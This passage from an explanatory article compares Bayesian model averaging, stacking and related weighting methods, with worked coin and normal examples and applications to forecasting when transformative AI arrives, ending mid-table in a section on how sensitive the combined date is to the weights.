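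The second average is hard to estimate from draws. A draw with θ = 0.999 gets a weight of 1,000, and the weights in this example have infinite variance, so a few extreme draws can dominate the result. The usual remedy is *Pareto smoothing*, which replaces the most extreme weights with values from a fitted curve. The whole algorithm, as Yao and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

1. Fit each model once to all the data and keep the parameter draws.
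2. For every observation and every draw, compute the ratio 1/p(yᵢ | θ).
3. For each observation, fit a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard curve for long tails) to the largest fifth of the ratios, and replace those ratios with smoothed values from the curve.
4. Average p(yᵢ | θ) over the draws, using the smoothed ratios as weights. The results form a table with a row for each observation and a column for each model.
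5. Look at the curve's shape parameter, which is larger for heavier tails. Where it exceeds 0.7, refit the model without that observation.
6. Search for the weights that maximise the objective.
7. Apply these weights to the models as fitted to all the data.

The search in step 6 is easy because any local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum. The tail in the four-toss example has a shape parameter of 0.5, so it would pass the check in step 5 despite the infinite variance. Statisticians are still improving the sampling step. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes a method that had the lowest error among those compared for four leave-one-out quantities, including the log density, but the test used only one held-out observation.

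### The fair coin again, and pseudo-BMA

Neither model of the fair coin has anything to fit, so leaving out a toss changes nothing. If the 0.6 model has weight w and the 0.4 model has the rest, the mixture's chance of heads is 0.4 + 0.2w. The objective is highest when this equals the observed frequency of heads, so

w = (heads/n − 0.4) / 0.2

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the weight is 52.5 per cent. Its standard deviation from one data set to another is 2.5 percentage points after 10,000 tosses and a quarter of a point after a million, so it settles at one half while the BMA weights keep swinging between the extremes. With the 0.42 and 0.6 models, stacking likewise settles at the blend that gives the correct forecast.

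*Pseudo-BMA* lies between the two methods. It keeps the form of BMA but replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of the leave-one-out densities, as Geisser and Eddy proposed in 1979:

wₖ ∝ exp(Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ))

This removes most of the sensitivity to wide priors, because each density comes from a model fitted to n − 1 observations. It does not correct the overconfidence, and for the coin it gives exactly the BMA weights.

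Yao and colleagues therefore proposed *pseudo-BMA+*, which allows for chance variation in the data. It gives the observations random weights that average one, recalculates the model weights, repeats this many times and averages the resulting model weights. It resembles BayesBag but needs no further model fitting, because it reuses the leave-one-out densities.

| Method, after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses | Weight on the 0.6 model | Forecast chance of heads |
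|---|---|---|
| BMA and pseudo-BMA | above 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 84% | 0.57 |
| Stacking | 52.5% | 0.505 |

### What a stacking weight measures

A weight of 52.5 per cent does not mean there is a 52.5 per cent chance that the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6. Suppose the analyst adds a third model, which puts the probability of heads at 0.5, and this model is true. An equal blend of the other two already gives the right probability for every toss. The true model's weight can therefore be anything from zero to 100 per cent without changing the mixture's expected score, provided the other two split the remaining weight equally.

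Exact copies behave in the same way. Only their total weight affects the objective, so a good model can get zero weight because its copy gets all of it. Since adding a copy cannot change the combined forecast, stacking is safer than BMA or equal weighting when the list contains duplicates, but the individual weights are hard to interpret.

A poor model, however, can receive weight if it predicts well where a better one fails. Suppose that model A gives a probability of 0.8 to what happens in nine cases out of ten but only 0.01 in the tenth, and that model B does the reverse. B's average log score is −4.17, far worse than A's −0.66, and after ten typical cases BMA would give B a weight far below one in a trillion. Stacking gives it 9 per cent. The mixture scores slightly worse than A in the nine cases but much better in the tenth, so its average score is −0.54, better than either model's.

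A theorem in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) explains why B's weight is close to 10 per cent. A model's stacking weight is approximately the probability that it will give the next observation a higher density than any rival does, provided that the highest density usually exceeds the others by a clear margin. This condition rules out duplicate models. When it holds, a model gets a weight of zero only if it seldom gives the highest density.

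The model with the largest weight is thus not necessarily the best one to use alone. It may predict best most of the time but have a poor average score because it occasionally predicts very badly. Yao advises against discarding models with small weights, and recommends a short list of carefully built models that differ as much as possible. A few widely separated models, which were a problem for BMA, are often useful for stacking because their errors may cancel.

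Stacking weights, like BMA weights, have the weakness that they sum to one however bad the models are. Nold and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted models and comparing it with the real data within groups that matter to the question. This check can show that even the best available blend fails to reproduce some feature of the data. Their example concerns differences in reading ability by gender and social background in an international survey of school pupils.

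### Experiments in the 2018 paper

The simplest experiment in the 2018 paper draws data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grows, BMA's weight concentrates on the model with mean 3, because that model's log score exceeds that of the model with mean 4 by an average of 0.1 per observation, or 20 points after 200 observations. Stacking's weights approach about 62 per cent on the model with mean 3 and 38 per cent on the model with mean 4. This blend has a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the best single model. In 500 repetitions, stacking had a higher log score than BMA except with extremely small samples.

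The older method, *stacking of means*, did badly on log score. It chooses weights using only the average prediction, and many sets of weights give an average of 3.4. Weights of 66 and 34 per cent on the models with means 1 and 8 give that average, and so do weights of 60 and 40 per cent on those with means 3 and 4, but the first pair produces a distribution with two widely separated humps and very little probability near the truth. Yao and colleagues averaged over the possible weights and got a broad, oddly shaped distribution. It still gave a good point forecast, with almost the same squared error as stacking of distributions, and both methods had a smaller squared error than BMA.

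With the sample fixed at 15 observations, adding more and more copies of the model with mean 4 made BMA's forecasts steadily worse but hardly changed stacking's.

A second set of simulations used an outcome that depended weakly on 15 variables, with samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions. In the M-open version, each of the 15 models contained one variable. Stacking of distributions had a better log score than stacking of means, BMA, pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+ and two ways of selecting one model. Pseudo-BMA+ was always better than pseudo-BMA. BMA scored about the same as pseudo-BMA and better than selection, but its advantage over selection disappeared as the sample grew.

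In the M-closed version, model k contained the first k variables, so the largest model was true. BMA and selection by marginal likelihood were the only methods that failed to find the true model in large samples, even though BMA should have done well in this setting. They failed because the prior on the coefficients, though reasonable for estimating them, did not match the values used in the simulation, so BMA's guarantee did not apply. Stacking's weights were unstable in the smallest samples.

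An alternative is to estimate the models' parameters and weights together, as one large mixture model. In a comparison using three one-variable models and 3 to 50 observations, stacking and pseudo-BMA+ predicted better than this joint fit in every case, and the joint fit took about 30 times as long. Strong correlation between the variables did not harm stacking.

The paper's two examples with real data are less conclusive. One uses 94 observations from US Senate elections between 1988 and 1992 to compare two theories of how people vote. Under the proximity theory, voters prefer the candidate whose position is nearest their own, while under the directional theory they prefer a candidate strongly on their side of the neutral point. The measures of the two theories are highly correlated, so the analysis averaged 48 regressions, none of which contained both measures. The table gives the estimated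 effects in one version of the data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Variable | One regression with everything | BMA | Stacking | Pseudo-BMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | −3.05 (1.32) | −0.22 (0.95) | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.02 (0.08) |
| Directional | 7.95 (2.85) | 3.58 (2.02) | 2.56 (2.32) | 1.60 (4.91) |

The single regression implies that candidates lose support by being nearer to the voters. All three averages remove that odd result. Stacking removes it by giving almost no weight to any regression that contains proximity, but the resulting standard error of zero is smaller than 94 observations can justify. Yao and colleagues prefer the stacked estimates because of their earlier arguments, not a test on new elections.

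The other example predicts which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh, all with arsenic in their wells, would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for the distance to a safe well and for the arsenic level, and very little to the most complicated of the eight models. It gave 9 per cent to a plain model with straight-line effects, even though the flexible model contains that model as a special case. Flexible curves tend to wobble at the edge of the data, and giving the plain model some weight flattens a doubtful dip at very short distances.

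Based on this evidence, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking in general and pseudo-BMA+ when computing time is short. The evidence comes mostly from simulations in which blends of the listed models could clearly outperform any single one.

### Weights that depend on the case

A single set of weights ignores useful information if the forecaster can tell in advance which model suits which case. Suppose an input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an event happens with probability x. One model always forecasts 0.5, and another forecasts √x. The second has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the first has the better expected score when x is between 0.25 and 0.67.

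*Hierarchical stacking* lets the weights vary with the inputs. Separate weights for each group of cases would overfit, since a small group might contain only a few observations. In the 2021 paper, Yao and colleagues write the weight of model k in group j as

wⱼₖ = exp(αⱼₖ) / Σₘ exp(αⱼₘ)

and give each αⱼₖ a normal prior with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, except that they fix α at zero for one reference model. If σₖ is close to zero, every group has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If it is very large, each group has its own. The method estimates μₖ and σₖ from the data together with the weights, so small groups stay near the overall average and large groups can depart from it. With continuous inputs, the αs become smooth functions.

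If two very different models are each right for half of the inputs, fixed weights of one half give every outcome about half the density that the right model gives it. Using the right model for each input would therefore raise the log score by about ln 2, or 0.69, per observation. In practice nobody knows the boundary between the two halves, and estimating it uses up data. With one outcome for each input and weights free to take any value, the method would pick whichever model happened to fit each outcome best.

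In *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026) used stacking to estimate the masses and radii of stars from quantities such as temperature and surface gravity, with modest results. They had 488 well-measured stars and held back a fifth of them for testing. They combined a neural network, a *Gaussian process* (which assumes that similar stars have similar masses) and a sum of many small decision trees. The table shows the versions that did not use luminosity.

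| Method | Average error, mass | Log score, mass | Average error, radius | Log score, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.6% | 1.19 | 1.8% | 1.50 |
| Neural network | 3.7% | 1.15 | 2.1% | 1.51 |
| Decision trees | 3.9% | 1.05 | 2.2% | 0.86 |
| Hierarchical stacking | 3.5% | 1.22 | 1.8% | 1.51 |
| Older empirical formulas | 6.6% | −0.3 | 2.4% | 1.43 |

With luminosity included, the stacked predictions had errors of 3.5 per cent for mass and 2.1 per cent for radius. For mass, stacking's log score was 0.034 higher than that of the best single model, with a standard error of 0.024, so luck could explain the gain. Stacking gave no detectable gain for radius. Most of the improvement over the older formulas came from the individual models.

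For mass, the neural network got most of the weight for unusual stars, such as cool ones, where the data are sparse, and the Gaussian process got most of it elsewhere. Lamirel and colleagues attribute the difference between the mass and radius results to the diversity of the models' predictions. Radius depends on the inputs in a simpler way, so the models agree more and there is less error for a blend to correct.

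### Models written by a language model

When a language model writes the candidate models, there is little reason to think that any of them is true. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, gave a language model a description of a forecasting task and had it write 250 statistical models as computer programs. The tasks were to predict the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The published method combines such programs by BMA, but Bhide and colleagues used stacking instead.

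| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 75.9%, 23.8%, 0.3% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 58.8%, 41.2% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 66.6%, 33.4% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA concentrated its weight on a single program each time and stacking did not, yet their test scores were practically the same, so the scores are no reason to prefer stacking's wider spread of weights. Bhide and colleagues regard that spread as a better picture of the uncertainty, but accept that the experiments do not establish this. In the flood task the two programs presumably made almost identical forecasts, and if so, dividing the weight between them expresses no extra uncertainty. The test was also weak, because it used only ten counties and a version of stacking that penalizes moving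 away from the BMA weights.

### Few observations

Stacking estimates its weights from data, so a short record makes them unreliable. After ten tosses of the fair coin, the formula above puts all the weight on one model unless there are exactly five heads, which happens in only a quarter of data sets. With six heads, stacking forecasts 0.6 for the next toss. BMA is far too confident after 10,000 tosses, but here it is more cautious than stacking, giving the 0.6 model a weight of 69 per cent and forecasting 0.54.

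The leave-one-out densities also become less accurate in small samples. Yao and colleagues found the approximation poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, and left fixing the small-sample behaviour to later research.

One remedy is a prior that pulls the weights towards equality. A simple way to do this for two models is to multiply the probability of each weight w by w(1 − w). With six heads in ten tosses, the most probable weight on the 0.6 model then falls from 100 to 58 per cent, and with 5,050 heads in 10,000 it stays at 52.5 per cent. But the forecaster must also judge how strong to make the prior, and this choice matters most when there are few data. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) reports that stacking can still perform poorly on relatively small data sets after such *regularisation*.

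### When the future differs from the past

Leave-one-out scores describe future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. In the example of models A and B, B predicted one case in ten well. If half of future cases are of that kind, B's weight should be 50 per cent, and keeping it at 9 per cent lowers the log score by an average of 0.51 per observation.

An analyst who knows the new proportions can give more influence to observations from the kinds of case that will become more common, but this makes the weights noisier. Hierarchical stacking doesn't need this correction if the kind of case is one of its inputs, because it already has separate weights for each kind. Neither remedy works if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

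When data arrive in order, leave-one-out densities test whether a model can fill a gap, such as a missing March between a known February and April. A forecaster needs to know whether the model can extrapolate, so stacking can instead use p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the model's density for yₜ given only the earlier observations. Analysts who suspect that conditions are changing can also count recent forecasts more heavily than old ones.

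In *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, Presicce and Banerjee (2026) use one-step forecasts to recalculate the weights as each new set of measurements arrives. Their method is for large datasets that vary over space and time, such as satellite observations of the Earth. Two parameters in their model are hard to estimate, including one that controls how quickly the correlation between places fades with distance, so they try a range of fixed values for the pair and treat each combination as a separate model. Fixing these values lets them calculate each model's forecasts from exact formulas, without lengthy simulation. The weights for each place at a given time maximise the average log score of the blended one-step forecasts made there up to that time.

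A model that forecasts the next step well may be poor at longer range, so Yao suggests scoring forecasts over the horizon that matters. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) does this when estimating the effects of policies. If the target is an average over several years, it holds out several years of data and chooses the weights that optimise the continuous ranked probability score of that average. Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to test. Twenty years of data contain twenty separate one-year forecasts but only two separate ten-year forecasts, and there is no past arrival of transformative AI to test forecasts against.

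### Truths that no mixture can reproduce

More data cannot help stacking recover the true distribution if no mixture of the models matches it. In the experiment with the mean of 3.4, even the best mixture is too wide, because the distance between the component means adds to its variance. Weights of 60 and 40 per cent on means 3 and 4 give the right mean but a variance of 1.24, where the true variance is 1.

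Yoo proposes a different way to combine distributions when the outcome is a sum of several quantities. The *Fourier transform* expresses a distribution as a combination of waves. When independent quantities add up, their transforms multiply, so the logarithms of the transforms add. Yoo takes a weighted average of these logarithms, undoes the logarithm and transforms back. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent on distributions with means 3 and 4, this gives a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, which is the true distribution in that experiment.

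The method would be a bad choice for rival hypotheses. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two arrival-date models, whose means are 2032 and 2055, it gives a single hump centred on 2041.2 with a standard deviation of 8.2 years, similar to the result of averaging their quantiles.

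## Evidence for setting weights before the event has happened

Bayesian model averaging and stacking both estimate their weights from outcomes. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but the first arrival of transformative AI will provide only one, too late to improve the forecast. With that single observation, stacking would put all the weight on whichever model gave the arrival date the highest density.

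Before the event has happened, forecasters who want evidence for their weights have to use other data. They can count the years that have passed without the event, score the models on quantities that are already observable, or discard simulation runs that conflict with recent measurements. They can also give every model equal weight instead of estimating the weights.

### Years without an arrival

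A model that gave a high probability to arrival by now should lose weight if nothing has arrived. By Bayes' theorem, each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to no arrival so far:

new wₖ ∝ wₖ × (1 − Fₖ(now))

Suppose two models have equal weights, and one gave a 15 per cent probability to arrival by now while the other gave 2 per cent. If the event has not happened, we multiply each weight by the probability that its model gave to non-arrival. This gives 0.5 × 0.85 and 0.5 × 0.98, so the new weights are about 46 and 54 per cent after rescaling to sum to 100.

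The shift is small because both models gave non-arrival a high probability. An arrival would be much more informative. Models A and B from the earlier example, with means of 2032 and 2055, gave probabilities of 31 and 2 per cent for arrival by 2030. Non-arrival by then would move the odds towards B by a factor of only 1.4, while an arrival in 2030 would move them towards A by a factor of 23.

The rule would barely change the weights on the five models that Epoch AI reviewed if transformative AI had not arrived by 2030. The models' probabilities of arrival by that year are between 1 and 8 per cent, so the weight on the biological model would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent, and every other weight would move by less than a percentage point. If transformative AI had still not arrived by 2050, the biological model would keep a weight of 37 per cent.

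Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used the same rule to weight rival priors for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Each prior starts from a different chance of success in 1956, the first year of research. If that chance is 1/X, then under Davidson's usual settings the probability of n failures in a row is (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n). The next table shows the weights of three such priors, which start out equal, after updating on 64 failures.

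| Chance of success in the first year | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is 9.5 per cent with equal weights and 5.4 per cent with the updated weights. Nearly all of the difference comes from the most optimistic prior, which had given AGI an 88 per cent chance of arriving by 2020. Davidson considered first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100 more reasonable. If those two values start with equal weights, updating lowers the forecast only from 5.2 to 4.4 per cent. If serious research is assumed to have begun in 2000 instead of 1956, there are far fewer failures to count and the update hardly matters.

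Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. In this framework, anyone who puts that probability much below 5 per cent must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson's central case also gave an initial weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. That component assigns a probability of 1 to AGI not arriving, so its weight rises with each year without AGI.

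The initial weights must not already reflect the years used to update them. Cotra's anchors, for example, already allowed for the absence of transformative AI by 2020. Penalising her model for the years before 2020 would use the same evidence twice, so only the years since publication should count.

The rule matters more when a forecast puts most of its probability on the near future. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent probability to an automated coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave slightly more than 50 per cent. If none exists by then, the odds favouring Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's will rise nearly fivefold.

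### Scores on intermediate quantities

Most arrival-date models also forecast quantities that can be measured before the event, such as the growth of effective compute, METR's time horizon or coding uplift. An analyst can score each model on these forecasts and set the weights by BMA or stacking.

The scores can separate two models only if both forecast the quantity and disagree about it. Cotra's anchors all used the same projections for algorithms, prices and spending, so the error in algorithmic progress counts equally against all of them and doesn't help identify the best anchor. The insight model makes no scorable forecast of compute.

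The analyst also has to assume that accuracy on the intermediate quantity carries over to the arrival date. That assumption fails when one part of a model forecasts the intermediate quantity and a different part turns that forecast into a date. Suppose in one model effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the start of 2027 and AI requires 10 orders of magnitude of growth, so it arrives in 2037. In another, compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and AI requires 4 orders of magnitude, so it arrives in 2035. Data then show that compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year, as in the first model.

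If the analyst scores whole models on growth, the first model gets nearly all the weight and the forecast becomes 2037. But the data contain no information about the requirement. If requirements of 4 and 10 were equally likely before, they still are, and the forecast should be split evenly between 2031 and 2037. When models can be separated into these parts, it is better to weight the growth rates and the requirements separately.

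The verdict can also depend on which quantity one scores. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of events relative to the *AI 2027* scenario for each quantitative prediction, where 100 per cent means on schedule and 50 per cent means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 65 per cent in February 2026 and about 75 per cent in July, when they had more data. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of predictions would have given 75 per cent in February too. At 65 per cent, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

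The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17 per cent of the predicted level, and that the 65 per cent mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading AI companies was at 80 per cent and later overtook the prediction. A model that relied on revenue would therefore have scored well, and one that relied on uplift would have scored badly. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI was speeding up AI progress.

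Even a forecast of a single quantity can score differently depending on how people measure that quantity. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a factor of 20 equals 19 months of progress, so a forecast could look accurate on one set of tasks and be wrong by more than a year and a half on another.

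METR has also revised its measurements. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because the revised measurements showed a faster trend than the old ones. They used the new data to change an input, which is often better than using it to change the weights. The measurements may also become less reliable just as they matter more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

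A forecaster's good technical record may also become a worse guide to their future accuracy. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting capabilities, while politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics. This is less of a problem for forecasts that assume only technical limits will hold back progress, as the AI Futures Project's do, unless they are read as predictions of the actual date.

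Intermediate data also provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Twelve monthly readings of one trend are strongly correlated, and if BMA treats them as independent, it will become overconfident even faster than usual.

### The November 2026 filter

Lifland and colleagues used an intermediate quantity differently in November 2026. They left their model unchanged and discarded the simulation runs that did not match a new estimate.

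The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

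METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred.

They then left the input distributions of the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The arrival dates in those runs form the new forecast.

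This is Bayes' theorem carried out by simulation. Runs that match the evidence keep their weight, and the rest are discarded. In a mixture, the filter also changes the weights of the components, because a component whose runs match more often gains weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 runs use the coding-uplift method and 200 of them match, while 2,500 runs use each of the other two methods and 25 of each match. The weight on uplift rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The filter also shifts the inputs within each method towards values that produce the observed acceleration.

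Lifland and colleagues compared the result with several simpler methods of dating the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of software uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
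| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Middle of 2028 |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Extrapolating it gives July or September, depending on whether one allows for parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating uplift gives December if Anthropic employees report their own uplift accurately, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago. Davidson's toy model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating takeoff.

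The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In most of the surviving runs, AI had better research taste by September 2026 than the simple extrapolation assumes. In the typical run, its taste roughly matched that of a median human researcher. The full model also lets further automation speed up research, whereas the linear extrapolation holds the pace constant.

Lifland and colleagues then added the condition that AI's acceleration had been 1.2-fold in May 2026, and the predicted dates became later. A filter on a single measurement fixes the level of acceleration but leaves its rate of growth to the model. The original filter would therefore pass a run that rose from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November. Its excess over 1 grew 14-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for a run that started at 1.2, so that run would probably reach the milestone sooner. The added condition removes such runs.

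They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They called their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary and reached no firm answer. They said that self-reports might be too optimistic a basis for the labour-uplift extrapolation, but that an exponential might be too conservative. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

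The estimate behind the filter is uncertain too. METR's estimates of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the filter should have used about 1.3 instead of 1.7. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

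Matching runs to 1.7 treats that figure as exact. A less strict filter would weight each run by how well it fits the estimate, allowing for the estimate's error. Suppose the model's accelerations for November formed a bell curve centred on 1.3, with 4 per cent of runs above 1.7, and the estimate had a standard error of 0.4. The most probable acceleration would then be about 1.4, because the estimate would be less precise than the model's forecast and so would get less weight.

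That calculation assumes the model's original distribution is right, but the surprise is a reason to doubt it. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave so large an acceleration a probability of less than 4 per cent, or fewer than 400 runs in 10,000. There are three possible explanations: the estimate of the acceleration is too high, the unusual runs were right, or the model is wrong in a way that affects every run. Filtering handles only the second. If the model's structure is wrong, the surviving runs match today's acceleration but may still give the wrong dates for what follows.

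The same surprise casts doubt on the agreement between the three August methods, which Kokotajlo had taken as a reason for slightly more confidence. Methods that share most of a model can easily fail together. If the distribution that gave the November estimate less than 4 per cent was his weighted mixture, then the uplift method, with half the weight, gave it less than 8 per cent. No choice of weights would have made that estimate likely unless one of the less heavily weighted methods had given it a much higher probability.

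The agreement among the November forecasts deserves similar caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra was working from the same METR report, so this extrapolation does not independently confirm the filtered date.

### The case for equal weights

When there is little evidence, estimated weights can be worse than no estimate at all. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Model averaging in ecology*, explain why by splitting a prediction's expected squared error into the square of its *bias*, the error that would persist with new data, and its *variance*, the part that comes from chance in the data. Suppose two models have no bias, their errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of σ². With weights of w and 1 − w, their average has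 a variance of

(2w² − 2w + 1) σ²

Equal weights halve the variance, to 0.5σ². Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.52σ², which is almost as good, so finding the best weights improves little on a reasonable guess.

Now suppose one model is better, with a variance of 1 against 1.5 for the other. The best weight on it is 0.6, which gives the average a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4 per cent more. An analyst who doesn't know the best weight has to estimate it, and the error in the estimate adds to the variance. If that error is unrelated to the models' own errors and averages zero, the expected variance is

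0.60 + 2.5 × (standard deviation of the estimated weight)²

The estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if its standard deviation is below 10 percentage points. In the fair-coin example, stacking needs about 625 tosses to estimate its weight that precisely. Ten tosses are far too few, and arrival-date forecasters have no outcomes from which to estimate a weight.

The same data often determine both the predictions and the weights, so their errors are related. Dormann and colleagues note that this can bias the average, and that averaging with estimated weights can do worse than using a single model. They cite studies from 1989 to 2015 in which estimated weights were often no better than arbitrary ones such as equal weights. More recent work also found that stacking can perform poorly on small data sets, even after regularisation.

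The argument carries over to mixtures because a mixture's probability of arrival by a given date is a weighted average of the models' probabilities. The argument is strongest when the models' errors are largely independent. If two equally good models have errors that correlate at 0.8, averaging them equally reduces the error variance by only 10 per cent, and the choice of weights hardly matters. Averaging removes bias only if some models err in one direction and some in the other, so it does not remove an error that all the models share.

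Dormann and colleagues make an exception for lists with many inadequate models, where estimated weights will typically do better than equal ones. Epoch AI's list may be such a case, since equal weights would give 20 per cent to the brain emulation model, which its staff weighted at 3 per cent on average. But judgment is noisy too, and individual staff weights on the biological model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. One person's weights could therefore easily be further from the best weights than equal weights are. A sensible compromise is to use judgment to remove unsuitable models and group near-duplicates, then weight the groups equally unless there is a strong reason not to.

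### What each substitute requires

| Substitute | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on non-arrival | Each model's probability of arrival by now | The starting weights do not already reflect the years counted |
| Scoring intermediate quantities | Repeated measurements of something the models all forecast | Accuracy on that quantity carries over to the arrival date |
| Filtering simulation runs | A simulation model and a measurement that some of its runs can match | The measurement is sound, and matching runs also get the later steps right |
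| Equal weights | None | The list contains no near-duplicates or clearly unsuitable models |

An analyst can combine these methods by starting from equal weights and updating on each kind of evidence, but must use each piece of evidence only once. An analyst who uses METR's estimate of acceleration to filter a model's runs, for example, cannot also use it to score that model against its rivals. Filtering on current acceleration also accounts for the fact that the superhuman AI researcher has not yet arrived, because a run in which it had arrived would show AI speeding up progress by much more than 1.7 times.

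## How far the combined arrival date depends on the weights

Forecasters who have no outcomes to learn from will disagree about the weights, so a user of their combined forecast needs to know how much that disagreement affects the arrival date. A large change in the weights hardly moves the median date in some mixtures, while a change of a few percentage points moves it by years in others.

### The effect of moving a little weight

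Suppose a forecaster takes a small weight ε away from model j and gives it to model k. The mixture's probability of arrival by date t then changes by

ΔF(t) = ε (Fₖ(t) − Fⱼ(t))

A mixture is a weighted sum, so moving weight from one model to another changes the combined probability by exactly the weight moved times the difference between the two models' probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, so moving one percentage point of weight never changes the combined probability by more than one percentage point.

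Shifting weight from one model to another can lower the combined probability of arrival by one date and raise it for a later date. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, the biological anchors model gave a probability of 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, while the brain emulation model gave 25 and 88 per cent. Moving ten percentage points of weight from biological anchors to brain emulation would lower the combined probability for 2050 by 2.2 points and raise the probability for 2100 by one point.

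The median can move much further than the probabilities do. Let m be the median and f(m) the mixture's density there. Moving the weight changes the cumulative probability at m by ε (Fₖ(m) − Fⱼ(m)), so the date at which the curve reaches 50 per cent has to move to make up the difference. Near m the curve rises by f(m) a year, so the median moves earlier by about

ε (Fₖ(m) − Fⱼ(m)) / f(m) years

A negative result means a later median. The formula also works for any other quantile, with that quantile's date in place of m. The formula divides by the density, so the median is least stable where the mixture puts little probability.

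The mixture of models A and B, whose means are 2032 and 2055, has such a place in the gap between its two peaks. The last column of the table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of weight from A to B.

| Weight on A | Median | Arrival by 2040 | Median moves later by |
|---|---|---|---|
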